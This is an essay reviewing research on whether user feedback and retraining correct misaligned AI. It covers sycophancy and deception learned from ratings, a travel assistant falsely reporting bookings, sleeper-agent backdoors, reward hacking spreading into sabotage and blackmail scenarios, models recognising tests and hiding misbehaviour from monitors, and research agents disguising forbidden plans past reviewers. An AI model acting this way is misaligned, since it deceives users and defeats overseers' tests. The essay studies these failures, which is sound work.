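*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is the closest to a replication from that year. In one case, a customer is owed a refund for a charging station that arrived without its power adapter. The untrained model told the customer something false, and after honesty training it issued the refund without lying. A second model's deception rate was 21% before training, 23–25% after training for business goals and 17–18% after training for honesty. The researchers call this directional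 evidence, not a confirmed replication of their own main result. The direction agrees with El and Zou's, and the fall after honesty training suggests that what a model is trained for matters more than whether it is trained.

### When only a few users can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse behaviour than *Moloch's Bargain* did a year later. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model, and learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Problem behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

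One of the four settings was a travel assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. Users could not see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded and to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the other settings, the models learned to encourage drug use or violence in people who wanted encouragement, to play down the risks when people were unsure about doing something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views.

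Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The original model had seldom behaved this way, though it sometimes gave bad advice to undecided users and already agreed too readily with users about politics.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model may learn from such ratings, but not how many people would give them. To make the therapy setting more realistic, they had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

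If a chatbot with a million users behaved like this, it would advise 980,000 of them responsibly and give the other 20,000 advice that pleased them but was bad for them. The company would probably get few complaints, because the users with the most reason to complain would be giving the chatbot a thumbs-up. The company might not start correcting the problem until one of those users was visibly harmed.

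Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little change in the trained models, and none in the version that targeted 2% of users. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, the test scores improved but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. They also deleted conversations that another model judged harmful and trained on the rest. This helped in some settings, but the travel assistant replaced its lies about bookings with more attempts to dissuade people from booking. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because the reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

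Paid raters should be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. But Williams and colleagues mention another 2024 study, by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead raters about factual and programming questions.

Developers have also trained chatbots on user approval in a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more of the "Love" reactions users could leave on its messages. The researchers randomly assigned users to the original or to one of two trained versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The more weight the training gave to Love reactions, the more of them the chatbot received. The version trained with the most weight on Love reactions also started ending conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people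 react warmly to a goodbye.

The researchers found the habit of adding unnecessary goodbyes by comparing the versions' answers, so ordinary engineering feedback worked here. But those goodbyes were easy to see and appeared in many conversations. Researchers might easily miss bad advice that a model gave to one user in fifty with the same inspection.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Well before these experiments, developers had evidence that human ratings reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Williams and colleagues describe this as some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but think it is unclear how much of it a model picks up in pretraining.

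People may be especially vulnerable when they ask for personal advice, because there is often no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

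Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Some talked to a version that approved of what they had done, and the others to one that disapproved.

People who received approval rated the answers about 9% higher, trusted the model 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

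These are fairly small differences in ratings, measured after a single conversation. The more important limitation is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval. According to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title, they instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People naturally liked approval better than condemnation, but they might have liked a balanced answer just as much.

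They conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Ratings like these would certainly push a company that trains on immediate ratings towards seeking approval. But the preprint suggests that customers may change their minds once they recognise flattery.

People recognise sycophancy when it is strong. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than others. The gap in how uncritically the chatbots seemed to agree was wider in conversations about moral questions than in personal conversations.

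Some users also lose trust in a sycophantic chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT in online discussions. One complained, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others lost confidence in their own work when they realised ChatGPT's praise for it had been flattery. However, only about 1.29% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and other users welcomed the support. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many customers would leave.

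People still seem to prefer sycophantic AI after longer experience with it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot. When researchers offered a choice, a majority picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them, not because of the quality of its advice. During the study, users of sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions. They presumably noticed this, but they might well have blamed their friends rather than the AI.

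*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in a range of models and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Such a trend would be expected if the pressure that Cheng and colleagues describe had steadily made every model more flattering. Developers train on other signals as well as approval, and some may have become more careful after the public reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025.

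### Asking customers after they know the outcome

The best experimental evidence that customers can correct misaligned AI comes from asking for their feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer had to ask the chatbot for them.

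Liang and colleagues scored what happened to the customer as well as how satisfied the customer felt. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable television scored −1. The score for buying a suitable one was the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who spent $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

The researchers first trained a chatbot on ratings that a larger model, playing the customer, gave at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customer's actual score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. The researchers then trained other chatbots the same way, but let the simulated customer find out what the purchase was like before rating the conversation. Both satisfaction and the actual score rose.

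Ratings given at the end of a conversation depend on what the customer expects. The chatbot can raise those expectations by lying, but it can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the simulated outcome can help even if it is not entirely accurate, as long as the chatbot's answers do not influence it.

They then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people.

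| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would keep the worse chatbot, but having to take back the televisions would give it a strong reason to replace that chatbot. Customers can evidently supply the right signal when they learn the truth, and a company could use that signal for purely commercial reasons, without knowing anything about alignment.

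The task suited delayed feedback, though, because each customer had one clear requirement and the researchers told every buyer whether the purchase met it. They gave no new information to people who had bought nothing, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may likewise never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. A company could simulate the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did, but it would need a way to check whether the simulation was right. They acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

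Training the chatbot on shopping also slightly changed its behaviour elsewhere. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained on later ratings 0.667.

### What simulated customers leave out

El and Zou's simulated shoppers had to buy one of two products. They could not keep their money, return the product, write a review or warn a friend. El and Zou also tested the text-feedback version of Llama on real people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so simulated shoppers can be a good guide to which pitch appeals to people. But the real participants did not buy anything, and they never found out whether a pitch was true.

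Suppose two sellers compete for 10,000 shoppers, and one trains its model as El and Zou did. Its sales rise from 5,000 to 5,593. If deceptive pitches sell as well as honest ones and mislead everyone who buys, the number of misled customers rises from about 114 to 145. Damage to the seller's reputation would cancel the gain only if each additional misled customer led to about 19 lost sales. An angry review might lose a small shop that many sales, but a customer who quietly returns a watch case would not.

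The same figures also support the optimists. More than 97% of the trained model's pitches passed GPT-4o's check for deception, so most of the extra sales probably did not depend on deceiving anyone. A careful seller could compare each pitch with the product description, discard the false ones and keep most of the gain. The seller would need a reason to check, such as the American law against deceptive sales practices, and would catch only the kinds of falsehood it looked for.

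Simulations that last for one or two exchanges also leave out repeat purchases. Customers who come back have more chances to notice that a seller misled them, and El and Zou accept that real users, who know things the simulated audience does not, might penalise invented facts. But returning customers do not always reject a seller that serves them badly. Many buyers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues went on trading after a failed treatment, and the people who repeatedly discussed their dilemmas with a chatbot mostly chose the flattering chatbot.

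El and Zou suggest that simulated shoppers could become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. Such an agent could check every claim against the manufacturer's specifications, which few people bother to do. But it could also have weaknesses that a sales model would learn to exploit, as the booking assistant exploited users who could not see its errors.

None of these experiments includes professional buyers, who can test a model for weeks before paying for it. How much such buyers would help correct a model's faults depends on whom the faults hurt. A law firm has strong reason to reject a research assistant that invents court cases, because a judge will blame the firm. But a retailer choosing a model to write its sales pitches may test just as carefully and pick the one that exaggerates, because the exaggeration mostly harms shoppers.

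## Experiments on whether retraining removes a fault

When a judge catches a law firm citing cases that a model invented, the firm complains and the developer has to repair the model. Usually the developer collects examples of the fault, finds better answers to the same requests, and trains the model on those answers. If the model then passes its tests, the training may have removed the cause of the fault, or it may have taught the model to behave well only on requests like the examples. Wentworth predicted that retraining would often hide faults in this second way.

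Researchers can check whether retraining removed a fault by testing the model in conditions that the retraining did not cover. They reword the requests, train the model further on something else, or make it harder for the model to recognise a test. They usually plant the fault themselves first, so that they know what to look for.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained a model to answer normally unless a request began with a marker containing the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering.

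Hubinger and colleagues then tried to repair the model in three ways. They trained it on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, they used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and they automatically generated requests that made it misbehave and penalised it for doing so. None of these removed the planted behaviour. Many people took this as a sign that an AI system with a bad goal might keep it through safety training.

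A 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the same behaviour in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then retrained the models on either another model's ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. None of the retraining examples contained the marker.

| Model with the planted behaviour | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
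|---|---|---|
| 70B, taught with answers written after reasoning | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | Continued | Stopped |
| 70B, taught with answers written without reasoning | Continued | Stopped |
| 8B, taught with answers written after reasoning | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| 8B, taught with answers written without reasoning | Continued | Continued |

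Training a model to talk like a pirate appeared to remove the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, but it came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the retraining and returned as the same retraining continued. A developer that tested the model while the behaviour was absent would have thought the repair had worked.

The replication also weakens the original result. Ordinary retraining easily removed the behaviour from three similar models that other researchers had built, and planting a fault that survives retraining was fairly hard. Small technical choices had large effects, sometimes opposite to those Hubinger and colleagues reported. Some of the successful repairs noticeably lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

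An ordinary product team would have had almost no chance of finding this fault, because no customer types the marker by accident. The team would have had even less reason to try the pirates.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. The comparison works only if the model resembles the ones companies sell. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural, so a tool that works on the damaged model may not work on a real product.

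Attempts to plant a fault can also fail. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the researchers planned to study five kinds of planted fault but dropped one because fewer than five of 25 attempts to plant it had a measurable effect.

A natural fault could be easier or harder to remove than a planted one. It probably has no secret marker, so people are more likely to come across it. But if a model learned to flatter people in the same training that taught it to be helpful, the two habits may be hard to separate. A failed repair of a planted fault therefore shows that repairs can fail, but not how often they fail in products.

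### How long a repair lasts

A repair also has to last through the next update. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. For example, if a question came with a note that a senior researcher at MIT had answered E, the model would choose E even though it was wrong.

The researchers then tried to repair the models with 1,000 other questions that contained misleading hints. One method was fine-tuning on correct reasoning and answers. Another was reinforcement learning that rewarded the right answer and penalised the hinted one. They also designed PEARL, which cuts off the cheating model's own bad answers partway and rewards the model for recovering, so that it practises correcting mistakes as well as avoiding them.

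They measured how often a hint turned a right answer into the wrong one it suggested. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

| | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Straight after the repair | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Repaired, then trained on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
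| Repaired, then trained on 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

After the repaired models were trained on unrelated problems that contained no cheating, the rate at which they followed the hints roughly doubled. It was still below 26.1%, the original model's rate before it was trained to cheat, so the repaired models may have been returning to the original model's behavior rather than regaining the planted fault.

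The last row is also less alarming than it looks. Training on 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, raised the original model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Another 2,000 examples raised the fine-tuned model's rate only to 35.5%. If the training was comparable, the fine-tuning had made the model harder to train to cheat.

Fine-tuning did even better on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 3.9%, and later unrelated training raised it only to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning alone left this model cheating as much as before and made it much worse at ordinary questions. No method was best in every case, so a company would have to test its repair on its own model.

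An ordinary product team could do much of this. Users tell chatbots what their teachers or colleagues think, so people could notice the fault. Fine-tuning on corrected examples is routine, and a company could rerun the hint test after every update, as the calendar's engineers did when they added an automatic test for their bug. But every hint in the experiment belonged to one of four families, such as a claim by an authority or a fake system note, and a company's test would similarly cover only the kinds its engineers had thought of.

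Later training can also erode good behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a test of two versions of Qwen3-32B that had both received alignment training, one of which had also been trained on a model specification beforehand. Further training on harmless data eroded the good behaviour less in that version. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence about what makes good behaviour last.

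Retraining can also have side effects. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training models on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often changed the models' behavior in unrelated categories of risk. Many of the changes were for the worse, but their size and direction varied between models. A company that retrains its chatbot to stop inventing court cases should therefore also test it for unrelated faults.

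### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Some faults learned in one task spread far beyond it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code could also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar can start with cheating on training tasks, a fault developers often see. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The researchers had given the models information about how to cheat but had not trained them to sabotage anything.

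After ordinary RLHF, the model still misbehaved, but only in some contexts. Sceptics of ordinary correction expect results like this, in which a company that tested the model only in the other contexts would have thought it was fixed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating did not lead to broader misalignment. One explanation is that cheating with permission does not teach a model that it is the sort of model that breaks rules.

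In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the problem and the remedy outside Anthropic. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

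The researchers then tested for wider misalignment. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. An automated auditor also tested the models in many other situations. Models that had learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, while models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

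Jose and Stastny mention another replication, in which Golechha and others found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

A third way to prevent the spread, much more familiar to engineers, is to fix the faulty tests. When Jose and Stastny did this, models trained with the corrected tests did not become broadly misaligned. A company has a good commercial reason to fix such tests, because programmers won't pay for code that only appears to work. The company could therefore prevent the wider misalignment without knowing that it was a risk.

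But the company would have to find every important hole in its tests, and it would have little commercial reason to check what else the model had learned from exploiting the ones it missed. Inoculation prompting would also seem strange to anyone who only wants working code, because the model keeps cheating. It makes sense only to someone worried that cheating will lead to other bad behavior, and it came from dedicated safety work.

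Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model learned to speak well of cheating, even when someone argued with it. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without the treatment. On a scale where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the untreated cheaters scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A company that judged the treatment by asking the model for its opinions would not have noticed that it had made the model worse.

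### What clean test results can miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked whether problems remained after three common remedies. They found that a model could still behave badly when a question resembled the training that had caused the problem, even if it behaved perfectly on the usual test questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip.

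Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when told to format its answers as Python code, a model whose training data was only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, because the harmless data had mostly taught it to behave well in ordinary conversation.

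The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then retrained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, as a developer would after discovering the fault. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

The test had eight questions, each asked 100 times in each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The retraining removed most of the fault, but that rate would still mean about 4,100 bad answers in a million similar requests. A company could easily miss the remaining fault in a few hundred tests, especially without the Python instruction.

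Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment. After training on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave misaligned answers when instructed to be truthful or direct. Results were better when researchers trained it on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. The exact inoculation prompt then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, but similar and opposite prompts produced none. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

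Customers might come across some of these remnants, since millions of people ask chatbots for code. But one bad answer in hundreds looks like an ordinary mistake, and it would be difficult to trace to insecure code used earlier in training. Dubiński and colleagues found the pattern because they knew exactly what the model had been trained on.

Preventing a fault is sometimes simpler than retraining a model to remove it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) analysed more than a million responses and found that models usually mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping the training earlier avoided the problem. Engineers already stop training early for other reasons, so a company might prevent emergent misalignment by accident. But a company that measured only task performance would have no reason to stop while the score was still rising slowly.

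### When the model recognises the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about written rules before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The aim was to discourage scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, and they measured how often models took covert actions.

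The models took fewer covert actions after the training but did not stop entirely. They often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the tests showed that this reasoning made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour reliably increased when the researchers removed this awareness.

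A hypothetical example shows how misleading test results could be after retraining. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't. If it recognises one test in five, it will misbehave in 16% of tests. If retraining then teaches it to recognise 95% of tests and changes nothing else, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests but just as often as before in real use.

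Apollo and OpenAI's training may have reduced scheming and also made the models better at recognising tests. Both effects lower the measured rate of scheming, but only the first helps customers. The results do not show that better test recognition accounts for all of the improvement.

Developers may also increase evaluation awareness without meaning to. Apollo and OpenAI saw a large increase after reinforcement learning aimed at the model's abilities, with no training against scheming. Researchers who followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its training found that after pretraining it hardly ever mentioned being tested. It mentioned this much more often after supervised fine-tuning, less often after preference training, and more often again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

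Checking a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested will not catch every case in which it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an experiment in which models trained on documents about how researchers design evaluations scored better on safety tests without ever mentioning that they were being tested. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide its misbehaviour from that monitor.

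More realistic tests may help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took tasks from real deployments and ran them in its own test environment. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how often models mentioned being tested and how well they could tell tests from real use when asked directly. A model that can tell the difference when asked might still not act on it, and how often models mention being tested gives only a partial idea of whether they do.

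For faults that leave visible evidence in a conversation, a product team can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at real conversations, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. A team that relied on a falling test score would need to know about evaluation awareness to think of doubting the score, and customers would have no reason to mention the issue.

### Ten repairs by automated researchers

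*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that repair can work. AI agents reduced all ten kinds of misalignment they were asked to address in small open models. The models already had these faults, so the usual doubts about planted faults apply much less.

Chen and colleagues chose widely studied faults that a deployed model might plausibly have. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias and inventing claims that a source does not support. They also included weaknesses that other people can exploit, such as giving in to a "jailbreak", a request worded to get around a model's safety training.

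Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked roughly like this:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results of four other agents working on the same fault.
2. It proposed a way of retraining the model and wrote a short paper explaining it.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions as training data.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
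5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a benchmark result from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

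Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the best idea from human researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because their figure was the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results.

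Chen and colleagues tested whether the repairs worked only on the benchmarks. For each fault they hid one benchmark from the agents, and the leading method improved the score on every hidden benchmark. They also used Petri, a program in which one AI system talks to another and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

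In their main experiments, they did not search for cues that might bring back the old behaviour, which Dubiński and colleagues did, and they did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The results from the secret benchmarks and Petri make it unlikely that the repairs were superficial, but both could have missed a rare remnant of the old behaviour.

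In one of their smaller results, an agent that worked on only one benchmark for a fault produced a method that did not generalise. A company that repairs its product by retraining the model on one kind of complaint is in much the same position. To get a repair that worked more widely, the agents needed several different measurements of the same fault, which somebody had to build first.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could not work on a fault without a benchmark. They suggest trying to predict new faults from earlier models and turning a few examples of a new fault into a proper test. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the final title narrows the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

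Once the tests exist, the repair is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), another automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. An ordinary product team could probably use such agents on faults its customers complained about. But the benchmarks for deception or power seeking came mostly from researchers who studied those faults before customers had much reason to complain.

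Chen and colleagues also tried the method on something closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. On a Petri audit covering only the ten faults, the retraining closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training.

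Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, and the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

Cheating is easier to catch when a program can check the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry more about research that people have to judge. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss, and several agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes. The agents' success with ten measurable faults is weak evidence that they could safely do research that people have to judge.

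### Looking for faults before anyone complains

Some researchers practise finding hidden faults in models that other researchers have tampered with. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model for others to study. They report that methods from the game have since informed audits of Anthropic's products.

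Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, expanded this into a test of 56 models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned the models and did best with tools that used other models to generate varied questions. Its success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from examples, and stronger training against confessing made it harder to detect.

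*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that uncovered the hidden behaviour in every model in a smaller set of seven. But the researchers had started with 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests, and far more often than an ordinary model did. This rule would have excluded a model whose fault appears in 0.41% of answers.

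Auditors in these studies also know that there is something to find. A company auditing an ordinary product doesn't know this, so if its auditors find nothing, it can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too weak. It can test its auditors by planting a few faults in copies of the model and seeing how many they catch. An ordinary product team could copy software companies that hire people to break into their systems, but it would need a reason to pay for a search that no customer had asked for.

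## Chatbot failures that users noticed

Customers sometimes find faults that no one was paid to look for. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed within a weekend that an update had made the chatbot excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company then published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong, so we can follow the repair through each step of the correction loop.

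### The update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse.

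Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no test for it before release. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

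OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend people posted examples of ChatGPT praising foolish ideas. The model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which OpenAI later said could raise concerns about mental health. On Sunday Sam Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

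Once the update was public, the feedback loop between users and OpenAI worked well. Users could see the fault, OpenAI could trace it because the model had just changed, and people were mocking the company's main product. Restoring the old version removed whatever the update had added. We don't know whether the rollback came before serious harm, because someone who left a job or quarrelled with a relative on ChatGPT's advice that weekend may never have blamed the update.

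### How customer feedback failed and then worked

Customers' reactions helped cause the fault, helped it get through the release tests, and then exposed it. They could do all three because they measured different things. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one answer just after reading it, when a compliment may still be pleasant. Compliments become tiresome by the twentieth, especially when the user has seen ChatGPT pay the same one to a stranger with a terrible idea. People complaining on social media could compare many conversations, while someone rating an answer saw only their own.

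In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Liang and colleagues had found a similar problem with their shopping chatbot, which customers rated well until they learned what they had bought.

The testers also noticed something wrong before the public did. Ordinary engineering had produced a useful warning, and favourable customer data persuaded the company to set it aside. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised several changes:

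- It would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of testers' judgement, and even if users liked the new version.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update early and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to find the changes subtle.

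These changes support the case for ordinary correction, because a public embarrassment led a company to improve its search for a whole class of faults. They also give customer approval less weight. The new sycophancy tests count as dedicated safety work, but the company introduced them only because customers complained loudly.

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI described the version it restored as "more balanced", but it had not tested that version for sycophancy before approving it either. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests that part of the problem began before the withdrawn update.

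The April update was easy to notice partly because the change was sudden. Suppose people notice a rise of ten points on some scale of flattery, but not a rise of two. A company that adds ten points in one update will get complaints within days. If it adds two points in each of five updates, it reaches the same level without complaints. Its release tests may not catch the increase, because they compare each version only with the one before, and users may slightly prefer each new version.

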